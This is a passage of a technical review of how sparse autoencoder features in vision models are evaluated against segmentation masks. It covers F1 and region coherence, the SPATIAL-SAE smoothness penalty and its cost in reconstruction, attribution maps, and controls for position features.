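The SAE clearly has the highest average precision, although it also used the most features per patch (379, compared with 256 for PCA and the matrix factorisation). The k-means result shows why a feature's top patches are poor evidence of overlap. With 16,384 clusters, each can be quite pure and still cover only a small part of a class.

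The two studies used different SAEs as well as different backbones, and average precision depends on how many patches without the class are in the test. CLIP's higher score (0.399, against 0.22 for DINOv3 here) therefore doesn't show that its features follow objects better.

Beattie and colleagues also tested a Matryoshka SAE that used only 6.5 features per patch. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 17% for the ReLU SAE. But it had a feature with an average precision of at least 0.3 for 41% of the classes, while the ReLU SAE had one for only 26%. Choosing the SAE with the lower FVU would therefore have meant choosing the one that agreed less with the masks.

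### Small objects on a coarse grid

Converting a mask to the patch grid can make a small object disappear. Suppose an image is divided into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and contains a bottle 10 pixels wide and 30 pixels tall. If the bottle is centred in a column of patches, it can cover 71% of each of two patches, and both would get the label "bottle". If it is seven pixels to one side, centred on the border between two columns, it covers at most 36% of any patch and no patch gets the label.

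Small objects that remain after the conversion are harder to match. If a feature's map has the right shape but lies one column too far to the left, its F1 is 0.90 for an object of 10 by 10 patches and 0.50 for one of 2 by 2. Choi and Lim found that performance dropped for small objects and attributed this to their 16 by 16 grid. An average over classes therefore depends partly on the size of the objects in the dataset, so it helps to report classes of large and small objects separately.

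### Choosing the best feature

When the best of several thousand features is chosen for each class, a feature can score well by chance, especially if the class is rare. Suppose a class appears in a single test image and covers one patch. With TopK and a budget of 16, about 16 features are active at that patch. If any of them is active nowhere else in the image, it has an F1 of 1 for the class, regardless of what it responds to in other images.

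The remedy is to choose the feature on one set of images and score it on another. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this separation for all explanations of neurons and features, and Choi and Lim follow it. Mencattini and colleagues test on images they kept out of SAE training, but they choose and score each class's best feature on the same images. Reusing the images probably matters little for sky and walls, which cover thousands of patches, and more for classes that cover only a few. The frozen-decoder baseline would again be a useful control.

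Even when the features are chosen fairly, the average score covers only a small part of the SAE. With 150 classes and 3,072 features, at most 5% of the features can be the best match for a class.

### Region coherence

Mencattini and colleagues also use masks to test the whole code instead of single features. If the codes reflect what the image shows, two patches of the same lawn should have more similar codes than a patch of lawn and a patch of road. Their region coherence score measures this difference in similarity within each image.

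They first remove unlabelled patches and patches on the boundaries between regions. They subtract each feature's average over the remaining patches, then compute the cosine similarity between the codes of every pair. Write $s_{\text{within}}(\delta)$ for the average similarity of pairs that lie in the same region at distance $\delta$, and $s_{\text{between}}(\delta)$ for pairs in different regions at that distance. With $\Delta$ for the set of distances at which both kinds of pair occur,

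$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{|\Delta|} \sum_{\delta \in \Delta} \big[s_{\text{within}}(\delta) - s_{\text{between}}(\delta)\big].$$

The score has to compare pairs of patches at equal distances because patches in the same region are usually closer together, and close patches have similar codes anyway. For example, codes might depend only on position, with a similarity of 0.8 at a distance of one patch and 0.2 at a distance of five. If 90% of the pairs within regions are one patch apart and the rest are five apart, their average similarity is 0.74. If 20% of the pairs between regions are one patch apart and the rest are five apart, their average is 0.32. The difference of 0.42 looks like good evidence of coherence, although the codes contain no information about the regions. Comparing pairs at the same distance gives a difference of zero.

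The ordinary TopK SAE had a coherence of 0.155. Scoring the backbone's own vectors the same way would provide a useful reference, since some of the coherence must come from them. The score also doesn't measure whether features keep their meaning across images. An SAE could use one set of features for the lawn in one photograph and an unrelated set for the lawn in another and still have high coherence, because the calculation never compares patches from different images.

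### Ratings of map quality

Comparison with a mask can't fairly score a feature that represents something the annotators didn't outline. The ratings that Mencattini and colleagues collected from a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, don't have this limit, because the model wasn't given the masks or the class names. It described what the highlighted patches showed and rated how well the map fitted that description.

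The rubric measures whether the map covers the whole object, stops at its edges, and does both in all seven of the feature's top images. A score of 10 requires complete and tight coverage in essentially every image. Maps that are on the object in most images but are clearly partial or loose get 6 or 7. Maps that mostly miss the object or cover the whole image get 2 or 3. Maps with no usable location, such as those that light up only the image border, get 1.

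A licence-plate feature could therefore get a 10 for map quality and still have a low F1 for "car". The drawback is that the model is given the map before it specifies what the map should cover. If a feature fires on half of every lawn, a lenient model could describe it as "the shaded part of the grass" and rate the coverage as complete.

The choice of features and images also affects the ratings. Mencattini and colleagues rated only the best feature for each class, so the averages describe an SAE's best matches rather than its typical features. Ranking images by total activation favours those where the feature covers a large area. Each ADE20K map received one rating, and the published error bars show variation between classes but not how much a second rating of the same map would differ.

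The ADE20K comparison left out the 18 of 150 classes for which at least one SAE had a best F1 of zero. Almost every patch has some active features, so a class with even one labelled patch should have a best F1 above zero. These classes probably had no labelled patches, either because they were lost when the labels were converted to the patch grid or because they didn't appear in the test images. The comparison on COCO-Stuff, a similar dataset with 171 classes, kept every class.

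### Testing only the strongest patch

Some datasets mark objects with rectangles, called bounding boxes, instead of exact masks. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these boxes for a simpler test called Spatial Localization Accuracy. This is the share of cases in which the patch that most activates a feature lies inside the matching object's box.

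Their SAEs had been trained on text. They fed patch vectors from a vision model into a language model and used the language model's existing SAEs, whose features already had written descriptions, to interpret the patches. For each of 380 COCO images, they took the three most active features at every layer. A second language model kept only those whose descriptions matched an object in the image, and the test then checked the location of the strongest patch. The results depended heavily on the vision model:

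| Vision model | With Gemma-2-2B | With Gemma-2-9B | With LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

I-JEPA learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image. Kravets and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training on whole images and captions does little to make it keep information about an object at the object's own patches. In one of their examples, a "cat" feature is most active at a background patch. CLIP's score also tripled when a larger Gemma model replaced the smaller one, so a single score for CLIP also depends on the choice of Gemma model.

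This test is much more lenient than F1. A feature passes if it is strongest on the cat's ear, even if it is nearly as strong on 200 background patches. Features for objects that aren't in the image are dropped at the matching step, so they never count as errors. A random patch passes as often as the box's share of the image, so if the boxes covered a fifth of the image on average, CLIP's 0.201 would be no better than chance. Reporting the average box size beside the score would show whether the score beats chance.

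### Regions from the model itself

Another way to avoid depending on annotators is to take the regions from the model under study. Liao, Yang and Wei did this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026). They averaged its attention weights over all layers and grouped patches that attend strongly to one another, with a small adjustment that favours nearby patches. For each feature active in an image, they computed the IoU between its active patches and the best-fitting group, and they averaged the results over 5,000 images.

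At layer 15, an ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.516, and an SAE trained with penalties based on the same groups scored 0.594. The comparison is partly circular because the training rewarded features for fitting the regions used in the test. Masks drawn by people would be a fairer test of the improvement.

The groups are an estimate of which patches the model treats together, although Liao and colleagues call them ground-truth labels. Because the score uses the best-fitting group in each image separately, a feature could match a lawn in one photograph and a car in the next and score well on both. The method's advantage is that it covers regions nobody has named.

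### Parts, textures and several features for one class

Scoring against whole-object masks penalises features that are more specific or more general than the labels. Suppose a car covers 40 patches and its wheels cover 6 of them. A perfect wheel feature has a precision of 1 for "car" but a recall of only 0.15, so its F1 is 0.26. A fur feature may cover a dog completely, but it also fires on a cat and a rug, so its precision for "dog" is low.

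Masks for parts solve the wheel problem. Benou and Riklin Raviv use PartImageNet, which has separate masks for parts such as a bird's head, wings and tail. To find the best feature for each part, they compute the correlation between each feature's values and the part's mask in each image, then average it over the images that contain the part, which doesn't require a threshold. For an on-off map like the one in the dog example, the correlation would be 0.67, close to the F1 of 0.69. *CFM* (2026) also uses part masks, and measures how consistently a feature locates the same part in different images and how much it spreads over other parts.

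*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify images through named concepts, notes that part masks are harder to use in crowded scenes, because the evidence for a part of one object may be influenced by another object. It therefore uses only images from the Pascal-Part dataset with a single annotated object. This makes scores easier to interpret, but it also removes the scenes in which a feature is most likely to activate on the wrong thing.

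Feature splitting lowers these scores too. *Med-SegLens* (2026) found it in models that outline brain tumours, where each type of tissue had several features that differed in location, shape and size. If two features cover one half of a tumour each and nothing else, each has an F1 of 0.67. Comparing the mask with a small group of features combined, as Klotz and colleagues do for whole-image labels, would give the pair an F1 of 1.

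## Training features to be spatially coherent, and what it costs

A feature that covers half of a region scores badly against the region's mask, but the usual training objective has no term that discourages this. In October 2026, Mencattini and colleagues added one in SPATIAL-SAE, which penalises an SAE for explaining neighbouring patches with different features. On photographs, the method improved every measure of overlap and coherence they tried, but it left much more of the variance unexplained.

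It targets fragmentation, in which several features split one concept between them and each has gaps in its activation map. To measure this, the paper compared how much of the variation in SAE codes and in ADE20K's masks falls at each graph frequency. Ordinary SAEs had more than four times the masks' share at the highest frequencies and less than the masks' share at the lowest. The pattern was nearly identical for four SAE designs and on COCO-Stuff. However, the masks outline whole objects, so correct features for wheels or window frames would also count as excess high-frequency variation.

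### A smooth part and a local part

SPATIAL-SAE writes each patch's code as a sum, $z_i = s_i + r_i$. The smooth part $s_i$ is for content that the patch shares with its neighbours, such as a wall. The local part $r_i$, which the paper calls the innovation, is for whatever differs from the surroundings, such as a thin pole in front of the wall. The training loss gains the term

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{\text{links}} \lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2 \;+\; \kappa\sum_i \lVert r_i\rVert^2 - \sum_{\text{links}} \lVert r_i - r_j\rVert^2\Big],$$

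where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the Dirichlet energy from the graph-frequency formula, added up over features, and it grows when neighbouring smooth codes differ. The last sum has a minus sign, so the local part pays less when neighbours differ. On its own, that would let the SAE lower its loss without limit by making the local codes larger and more uneven. The middle term prevents this, with $\kappa$ equal to the constant $\lambda_{\max}$ from the same formula.

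The 4 by 4 grid shows the effect. The table gives the penalty for features with a value of 3, before multiplying by $\mu/2$:

| Active patches | In the smooth part | In the local part |
|---|---|---|
| Central 2 by 2 block, one feature | 72 | 174 |
| Same block, left half one feature and right half another | 108 | 138 |
| One patch in the interior | 36 | 25 |

In the smooth part, splitting the block between two features raises the penalty by half, whereas the standard loss would treat the two versions alike. In the local part, the split version is cheaper. A single active patch costs less in the local part, and a solid block costs less in the smooth part. (Actual training divides each part's penalty by the number of features assigned to it, so the balance between the two columns changes.)

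The encoder uses neighbouring patches too. It estimates a patch's smooth code from up to 12 of them, without using the patch's own vector. A second encoder then encodes the remainder as a local code. With TopK and a budget of 16 active features, the smooth code uses 14 from a dictionary of 2,688, and the local code uses two from a dictionary of 384.

### Recovering known concepts

The first test used artificial data with 256 known concepts. In each 16 by 16 grid, nine concepts covered smooth regions and four appeared as small patterns on alternating patches. Mencattini and colleagues avoided generating the grids from the probability model behind their penalty, because a method that assumes that model would be expected to outperform the others on such data.

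Recovery of the true concepts improved in 288 of 300 settings, averaged over four SAE designs. It improved in all 300 for TopK and BatchTopK, and in about 85% for ReLU. Reconstruction got worse in every comparison for those three designs and better in every comparison for JumpReLU.

The figure of 288 overstates what the penalty achieves, because in these experiments SPATIAL-SAE received the smooth and local components of the data as separate inputs, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. Nobody has the separate components for a real backbone. In a TopK ablation on 159 configurations, a model that received the separate components but had no spatial penalty beat the ordinary SAE in 98 to 99% of cases.

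A better test of the penalty compares two models that both receive the components. At the strength used for the 300 settings, adding the penalty improved the match with the true directions in 83% of configurations and F1 in 85%. At about a third of that strength, the figures were 96% and 91%, and at three times the strength, they were 64% and 79%. The penalty therefore helps on data of this kind if someone tunes its strength, but that requires a way to tell when the concepts have improved.

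### Results on photographs

On real activations, SPATIAL-SAE has to estimate the two parts itself. In the DINOv2 test on ADE20K, using TopK with 16 active features per patch, it raised normalised F1 from the ordinary SAE's 57.5 to 65.4 and region coherence from 15.5 to 25.9 (both multiplied by 100). It also lowered R² from 70.4% to 52.4%, so the FVU rose from about 0.30 to 0.48. The other three designs gained 4.4 to 5.0 points of normalised F1 and lost 10.8 to 16.8 points of R².

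The improvement also appeared on COCO-Stuff, a dataset they hadn't used to choose the settings. When they retrained on it with the same settings, normalised F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points and coherence by 6.5 to 9.0. The language model's ratings of map quality rose by 0.34 to 0.74 on a ten-point scale.

More active features raise R² and lower normalised F1 in the ordinary SAE, and the same is true of SPATIAL-SAE. These are the TopK results on ADE20K:

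| Active features | R², ordinary | F1, ordinary | R², SPATIAL-SAE | F1, SPATIAL-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 65.4 |
| 32 | 78.1 | 56.1 | 57.5 | 63.0 |
| 64 | 83.3 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| 128 | 87.3 | 48.3 | 64.9 | 58.9 |
| 256 | 91.2 | 48.0 | 69.1 | 57.3 |

With either method, someone who chose a budget by reconstruction alone would pick the SAE whose features match the masks worst.

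SPATIAL-SAE has the higher F1 in every row, but each row compares SAEs with very different reconstructions. At similar R², most of the advantage disappears. With 256 active features, SPATIAL-SAE has an R² of 69.1 and an F1 of 57.3, almost the same as the ordinary SAE with 16 (70.4 and 57.5). At an R² of 61.1, its F1 is 61.0 against the ordinary SAE's 58.0, with eight times as many active features. This comparison somewhat disadvantages SPATIAL-SAE, because the threshold of zero penalises its extra weak activations. Still, the training penalty is mainly useful for reaching F1 scores above 58, which the ordinary SAE didn't reach with any number of active features, and those scores come with an R² of about 65 or less.

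### Where the reconstruction is lost

The loss in reconstruction quality is greater at fine spatial scales than at coarse ones. Mencattini and colleagues split the activations and the reconstruction errors by graph frequency and computed R² for each range. The ordinary SAE's R² was higher by 0.11 at low frequencies, where activations change gradually across the image, and by 0.37 at high frequencies, where they change from patch to patch.

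They describe the high frequencies as the range "where concepts do not live". That is true of ADE20K's masks, which mostly cover large regions and contain little detail once converted to a 16 by 16 grid, but it isn't necessarily true of the backbone. Edges, textures, object parts and small objects all produce rapid changes between patches, and the masks omit many of these features. Some of the lost variance may be noise, but comparing the spectrum with masks can't show how much. A more direct test would be to put the reconstructions back into the backbone and measure its performance on tasks that need fine detail.

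### Raising coherence by oversmoothing

A feature with the same value at every patch pays no penalty in the smooth part. If the penalty is strong enough, the SAE can do better by flattening its maps than by finding regions. The ablation of penalty strength shows this happening. It used TopK with a simpler encoder that does see the patch's own vector, and the values are median changes over 14 matched pairs, in percentage points for R² and F1:

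| Change in $\mu$ | R² | Normalised F1 | Coherence × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001 | −5.5 | +6.5 | +2.5 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | −25.9 | +6.8 | +0.1 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | −27.9 | −43.1 | +16.0 |

In the last step, normalised F1 falls sharply while region coherence makes its largest gain, rising in all 14 pairs. The gain of 16.0 (0.16 on the original scale) is about as large as the ordinary SAE's entire score of 0.155. Anyone who tuned the penalty by region coherence would therefore choose the worst of these SAEs. Mencattini and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.001 because the next step worsened reconstruction too much for a similar gain in F1.

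Region coherence is still vulnerable to this, even though it only compares pairs of patches at equal distances, because the cosine similarity it uses, after subtracting each feature's average, ignores size. Suppose a code has one feature, with a value of 1.01 on a lawn that covers a tenth of the image and 0.99 everywhere else. After subtraction, the lawn patches are slightly positive and the rest slightly negative. Any two patches in the same region then have a similarity of 1, and any lawn patch has a similarity of −1 to any patch outside the lawn. The coherence is 2, the highest possible value, even though the feature is active at every patch and so has an F1 of only 0.18 for "grass". The strongest penalty may well have produced a milder version of this.

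The other ablations also show that coherence can rise without overlap improving. When the smoothness penalty was applied to the whole code, without a local part, coherence at $\mu = 0.001$ was on average 2.9 points higher than with two parts, but normalised F1 was 6.1 points lower. Estimating the smooth part with a simple weighted average of the neighbours, instead of attention, raised coherence over the simpler encoder in 86% of pairs but raised F1 in only 43%. When training rewards smoothness, a smoothness score mostly confirms that training worked, so evidence that the features are good has to come from another measure. A random dictionary trained with the same penalty would also be a useful control.

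### Edges, thin structures and small objects

Even a moderate smoothness penalty counts against some correct maps. A pole one patch wide that crosses a 16 by 16 grid from top to bottom has 32 links along its sides. A 4 by 4 square in the interior covers as many patches but has only 16 links around it. The smoothness penalty would therefore be twice as large for a perfect feature for the pole as for a perfect feature for the square. A feature for the separate windows of a building would have the same problem.

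The paper addresses this with the local part, whose penalty favours contrast with the neighbours. The smooth code represents the wall, and the local code represents the pole. This is a sensible design. The ordinary SAE's reconstruction advantage over the local part alone shrinks as frequency rises, which is some sign that the local part specialises in rapid changes, as intended.

It's less clear whether the local part is large enough. With TopK, it has two of the 16 active features. Mencattini and colleagues chose this split mainly by normalised F1, which excludes classes that a linear probe can't detect well. Those classes probably include many small or thin objects, which therefore had little influence on the choice. Region coherence excludes patches on boundaries. The large loss of R² at high frequencies also suggests that two local features per patch can't replace all the detail that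 the smooth part discards. Reporting F1 separately for large, small and thin objects would help show whether the local part needs more features.

The smooth part also changes what an activation map means. Its encoder doesn't use the patch's own vector, so a smooth feature can be active at a patch that contains no trace of it. For example, if a wall surrounds a light switch that fills one patch, the wall feature may be active there too. The map looks more complete, but the activation at that patch is predicted from the neighbouring patches.

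### Smoothness over time in text and video

Training for coherence doesn't always worsen reconstruction by the same amount. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models so that a fifth of the features, meant to capture a text's topic, would change slowly from token to token. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK.

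They used a contrastive loss, which is lower when a token's code resembles the previous token's code more than codes from elsewhere in the batch. Giving every token the same code doesn't lower this loss, so it discourages the collapse that a plain smoothness penalty allows. Replacing it with a penalty on squared differences lowered probing accuracy for a text's subject by 0.07 on a smaller model. The contrastive loss may also have done little harm because only 20% of features had to be smooth, compared with 88% in the TopK version of SPATIAL-SAE.

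However, a contrastive loss can make reconstruction worse. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to DINOv2's vectors for the same patch in consecutive video frames. The average correlation of a feature's values from one frame to the next rose from 0.277 to 0.299, while R² fell from 0.454 to 0.320. Another version had an R² of 0.281 and a correlation of 0.462, which is higher than DINOv2's own 0.435. This could mean that the SAE isolated stable concepts or smoothed away real changes.

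They also tried smoothing the codes of an ordinary SAE after training, by averaging each frame's code with earlier ones. The correlation hardly changed, and a classifier's accuracy at recognising actions from the codes fell from 19.1% to 7.1%. Smoothing was therefore no substitute for learning different features with the contrastive loss, which raised accuracy from 19.1% to 20.2%.

### Linking patch features to whole-image features

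The Local-Global SAE of November 2026 adds a different kind of structure, at almost no cost in reconstruction. After training a patch SAE and a whole-image SAE separately, Benou and Riklin Raviv fit the sparse matrix $C$ that links them. It predicts the whole-image code from the patch features' averages over the grid, $\bar{z}_{\text{patch}}$:

$$\hat{z}_{\text{image}} = \text{ReLU}(C\,\bar{z}_{\text{patch}} + b).$$

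Finally, they alternate between adjusting the patch SAE to improve this prediction and refitting the matrix.

On DINOv2, with 12 active features per patch, the patch SAE and an ordinary TopK SAE scored almost the same. Their R² values were 0.943 and 0.942, respectively, and 1.5% and 1.6% of their features never activated.

Using PartImageNet, Benou and Riklin Raviv checked whether the matrix links the whole-image features for 11 kinds of object to the patch features for their parts, such as birds to heads, wings and tails. With CLIP as the backbone, the links had an F1 of 0.893, compared with 0.714 for links inferred from how often the same features occur together. Adjusting the patch SAE raised the share of correct links found from 0.675 to 0.889.

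This is useful evidence that R² and L0 can miss a change in what the features can be used for. It isn't evidence about spatial coherence, because the matrix uses only averages over the grid. The patch features matched masks better than those of three earlier methods, but the comparisons didn't include the same patch SAE without the links, so they can't show that linking improved the maps.

### Choosing between two SAEs that rank differently

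When one SAE has lower FVU and another overlaps better with masks, as with the two TopK versions at a budget of 16, the first step is to compare them over a range of budgets. A user who needs an R² of about 70% gains nothing from SPATIAL-SAE, which matches the ordinary SAE's F1 there but uses 16 times as many active features. If an R² of 50 to 60% is acceptable, SPATIAL-SAE does give better overlap with the masks.

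How much reconstruction to give up depends on the job. If people will read the activation maps, for instance to check whether a classifier relies on water to recognise boats, overlap should count for more, preferably measured on masks for the relevant concepts. FVU should count for more if the reconstruction will replace the backbone's activations, or if the aim is to find things that nobody has labelled. The backbone's own loss is then worth checking too, since a few long vectors can dominate the FVU. Overlap averaged over ADE20K's classes is a poor guide for cracks, wires or small lesions, and a small set of masks for those objects would be more informative than either that average or FVU.

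There may be no SAE that suits every purpose. Dokme and Vishwanath got their best reconstruction, stability over time, action recognition and monosemanticity from four different contrastive settings. Using two SAEs is practical because both train quickly. On one GPU, Mencattini and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on ADE20K in two to three minutes and SPATIAL-SAE in about ten. A user can read SPATIAL-SAE's smooth maps first, then use the ordinary SAE to look for details they leave out.

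## Checking why a feature activates where it does

A feature's map can be coherent and closely fit an object's outline, yet mislead readers about what the feature represents. Attention moves information between patches, so the feature may be responding to something in another part of the image. The feature may also respond to a position in the frame, whatever the image shows there. A test that seems to link a feature to an object may have detected only the object's position.

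### Evidence in another part of the image

Suppose a photograph shows spilled pills on a bare floor. The pill patch's vector has 4 units along a "pills" direction, and the floor patch's vector has none. An attention layer moves information between patches and can write it along a new direction, such as "despair". If the floor patch attends to the pill patch with a weight of 0.9, the layer adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units of "despair" to the floor patch's vector. If the pill patch attends to itself with a weight of 0.1, the layer adds 0.4 units to the pill patch's vector. The activation map of a despair feature is then brightest on the floor, although all the evidence comes from the pills.

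Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a feature much like this in CLIP. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation, traces an activation back to the image in four steps:

1. Pick the patch where the feature is most active, and treat its value there as an amount of relevance to distribute.
2. Pass the relevance back through the SAE's encoder to the entries of that patch's activation vector.
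3. Continue back through the transformer layer by layer, giving each input a share that reflects its contribution. At an attention layer, some of the relevance moves to the patches that supplied the information.
4. Record how much relevance arrives at each patch of the image.

The result is an attribution map, which in the example would assign all 3.6 units at the floor patch to the pill patch. The real feature, which Han and colleagues named "Despair", is most active on a patch of background, but its attribution map highlights spilled pills. They report that the feature fires only when the pills appear with a frowning face.

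They checked their maps with an insertion test. It starts from a blank image, adds patches of the photograph in order of attribution, and records how much of the feature's activation returns after each addition. A second run adds the patches in order of activation instead. For an image of four patches, the results might look like this:

| Patches inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
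| In order of attribution | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In order of activation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |

The area under the first curve is 0.85 and the area under the second is about 0.43, so attribution found the important patches sooner. In the real tests, attribution did better than activation across CLIP's layers, and even features whose maps look local showed a modest gain. Han and colleagues tried four ways of computing attribution, and the best was AttnLRP, a set of rules for splitting relevance in transformers.

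In a later paper, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, the same team (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) repeated the test with the same backbone and SAE design but described the result more cautiously. They write that attribution "generally" outperforms activation and don't claim to have formally identified causes. The test may also be easier to pass than it looks, because adding the main object of a photograph early probably revives many features, whichever feature the map was for. A useful control would be to insert patches in the order given by a different feature's attribution map for the same photograph.

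An insertion test shows which patches are sufficient to activate a feature. To find out which are necessary, a researcher has to delete patches from the original photograph. The two tests can give different results. If a feature needs both pills and a face, deleting either one deactivates it, but inserting either one alone doesn't activate it. If a feature responds to dogs and the photograph shows two, inserting one dog activates it, but deleting one may have little effect. A researcher can distinguish these cases by running both tests.

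### How common the mismatch is

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features at each layer of CLIP and counted those whose most active patches didn't match their attribution maps. Such features were rare before layer 9, and all the early cases were active only at the class token, which doesn't correspond to any location in the image. The share of mismatched features peaked at about 14% at layer 22, near the end of the network.

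A count of 14 in 100 features is compatible with a true share of roughly 8 to 22%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements were subjective. The first 100 features may also not be typical, because their SAEs use the Matryoshka design, in which the earliest features tend to be the most general. The rate for the whole dictionary could therefore be lower. They also did not inspect an SAE with a random dictionary, so the 14% may reflect CLIP's attention as much as the trained features.

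The mismatched features in late layers often represent abstract concepts. Kim and colleagues describe one that activates at seemingly arbitrary patches. They named it "Three" because its attribution maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. No object mask would match its activation map, so its overlap score would be low, wrongly suggesting that the feature has no meaning.

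Attribution can also produce a map for a class-token feature, which has no activation map. For a feature that Kim and colleagues call "Green Image", the attribution maps highlight green regions throughout the scene.

### Features that avoid the object

A feature can even activate outside the object it depends on, and not on the object itself. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2 and ranked them by how much they contributed to a linear ImageNet classifier. For many classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the most important features was active across much of the image but not on the animal. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" features.

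An Elsewhere feature looks like a background feature, but it stops activating when the animal in the image is masked. Fel and colleagues showed this by masking different parts of the image and recording which masks removed the feature. The resulting attribution map highlights the animal, while the activation map highlights everything around it. Fel and colleagues interpret the feature as meaning roughly "the object is in this image, but not at this patch", and warn that its activation map could make a classifier appear to rely on the background.

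Such a feature can get a very high spatial score. Suppose a rabbit covers 60 of 256 patches and grass covers the other 196. If the feature is active on 190 of the grass patches and nowhere else, its F1 is 0.98 for "grass" and 0 for "rabbit". Its map is also one large connected region, so it will score highly on measures of coherence.

Photographs of grass without rabbits would expose the mistake. If the test set has ten photographs like this one and 90 with the same amount of grass but no rabbit, recall for "grass" drops to about 10% and F1 to 0.18. A segmentation dataset may not include enough photographs of grass without rabbits, so it is safer to edit the rabbit out of this one. The feature could respond to a grey hole left in the lawn, so filling the hole with grass from elsewhere in the photograph is a better test.

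### Features for a place in the frame

The 20 row and column features that Mannes and colleagues found in one vision transformer are active in the same bands of the grid in every image. To check that the bands don't come from typical photographs, with sky at the top and ground at the bottom, they rearranged the patches before the first layer. This is like cutting a photograph into patch-sized squares and putting them back in a random order. The content moved, but the bands stayed where they were. (The shuffle test for scores instead moves the finished activation vectors.)

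They then trained a linear probe to identify which of the 196 grid positions a vector came from, again with rearranged patches so that the content gave no clue. Chance is 0.5%. They removed features by setting them to zero in the SAE's code:

| Features removed | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| 20 random features | 99.1% |
| 4 position features | 95.9% |
| 8 position features | 60.5% |
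| All 20 position features | 22.9% |

The random set is a weak control because the typical SAE feature fires on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, while the position features fire on 14 to 31%. Removing 20 random features therefore changes very little. To address this, Mannes and colleagues ran a second comparison with random features that fire about as often and as strongly as the position features. Accuracy was still 100% after removing the matched features, but fell to 16.6% after removing the position features.

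However, the low accuracy partly reflects what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding the SAE's reconstruction error back to each vector raised accuracy without the position features from 16.6% to 67.2%. Across the four models tested, accuracy recovered to between 57% and 93%. The features evidently carry much of the positional information, but a probe can recover a good deal of it from the reconstruction error.

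Another control supports their finding that swapping these features between patches lowers classification accuracy. It replaces the features' values in each patch with those from the same patch of a different image, so every value is replaced but each patch still receives values for its own position. This swap lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, so the backbone relies on the position the features encode.

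Selectivity for rows and columns is one way to find such features. Fel and colleagues use entropy instead, which measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over the grid. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's total activation, summed over many images, that falls at position $i$, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A feature spread evenly over 256 patches has an entropy of 8. A feature spread evenly over a single row of 16 patches has an entropy of 4, as does one spread evenly over a 4 by 4 block in a corner. The row feature has a row selectivity of 16, but the block feature scores only 4 for both rows and columns, so a search by selectivity is more likely to miss it. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found low-entropy features for areas such as the left or bottom edge, and three features that encode left, right and bottom and fire throughout the dataset. Low entropy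 doesn't prove that a feature encodes position, because a feature for sky will also favour the top of the frame. Rearranging the patches would distinguish a sky feature from a position feature.

A feature for something else can also depend partly on position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) identifies position features at several layers. Those in early layers cover narrow rows, columns or single patches, while later ones cover more diffuse areas. The paper also estimates which early features contribute to a later one. One feature in the fourth layer activates on the left side of an object, and its inputs include a broad position feature built from narrower ones. Such a feature shouldn't be dismissed as purely positional, because where it activates also depends on the object.

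A feature that depends only on position can still match a mask. Suppose a feature is always active on the bottom four rows of a 16 by 16 grid, and the floor fills the bottom five rows of each photograph. Its F1 for "floor" is 0.89. A baseline that uses only position would reveal this. For each class, the baseline is the fixed set of grid positions that best matches the class's masks in one set of images, and it is scored on another set. If an SAE feature doesn't beat this baseline for "floor", its F1 is no evidence that it detects the floor.

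### Tests that detect position instead of content

Even if a feature or backbone does represent an object, a test for this can succeed for the wrong reason. *Sparse Groundings* gives an example with SigLIP 2. Researchers often test a backbone by selecting the patches that cover an object, pooling their vectors and training a probe on the result. Such a probe identified which cell of a 7 by 7 grid contained the object with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the cells) of 0.991, where chance is about 0.02. This looks like strong evidence that the vectors represent the object's location.

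The benchmark then replaced the photograph with a uniform blank image and read the vectors at the same patches. Accuracy was 0.998, even though there was no object to locate. Each patch's vector contains information about the patch's own position, and the evaluator had used the object's location to choose the patches, so the choice of patches revealed the answer. Accuracy on the blank image was at least 0.978 for all eight representations in the benchmark, which come from six vision encoders and two SAEs.

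This test can't determine whether SigLIP 2 represents where objects are. One remedy is to pool vectors over the entire grid, so that the choice of vectors contains no information about the object. If the probe then succeeds on photographs of objects but not on blank images, the object must have contributed to its success.

*Sparse Groundings* also includes a matched-background control, which uses the same number of patches from the same image but excludes the object. On every encoder, probes could also recover the object's identity and attributes from these background patches, as one would expect if attention spreads that information across the image. A probe's success on the object's patches therefore doesn't show that the information is only there.

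On natural photographs from LVIS, a dataset with labelled objects, features pooled from the object's own patches beat the strongest control for five of the six encoders. The exception was the Masked Autoencoder. Gohil and colleagues found no spatial structure beyond chance in SAE features from this type of backbone. Because the two studies use different measures, their agreement makes it more likely that the backbone is responsible rather than a quirk of either test.

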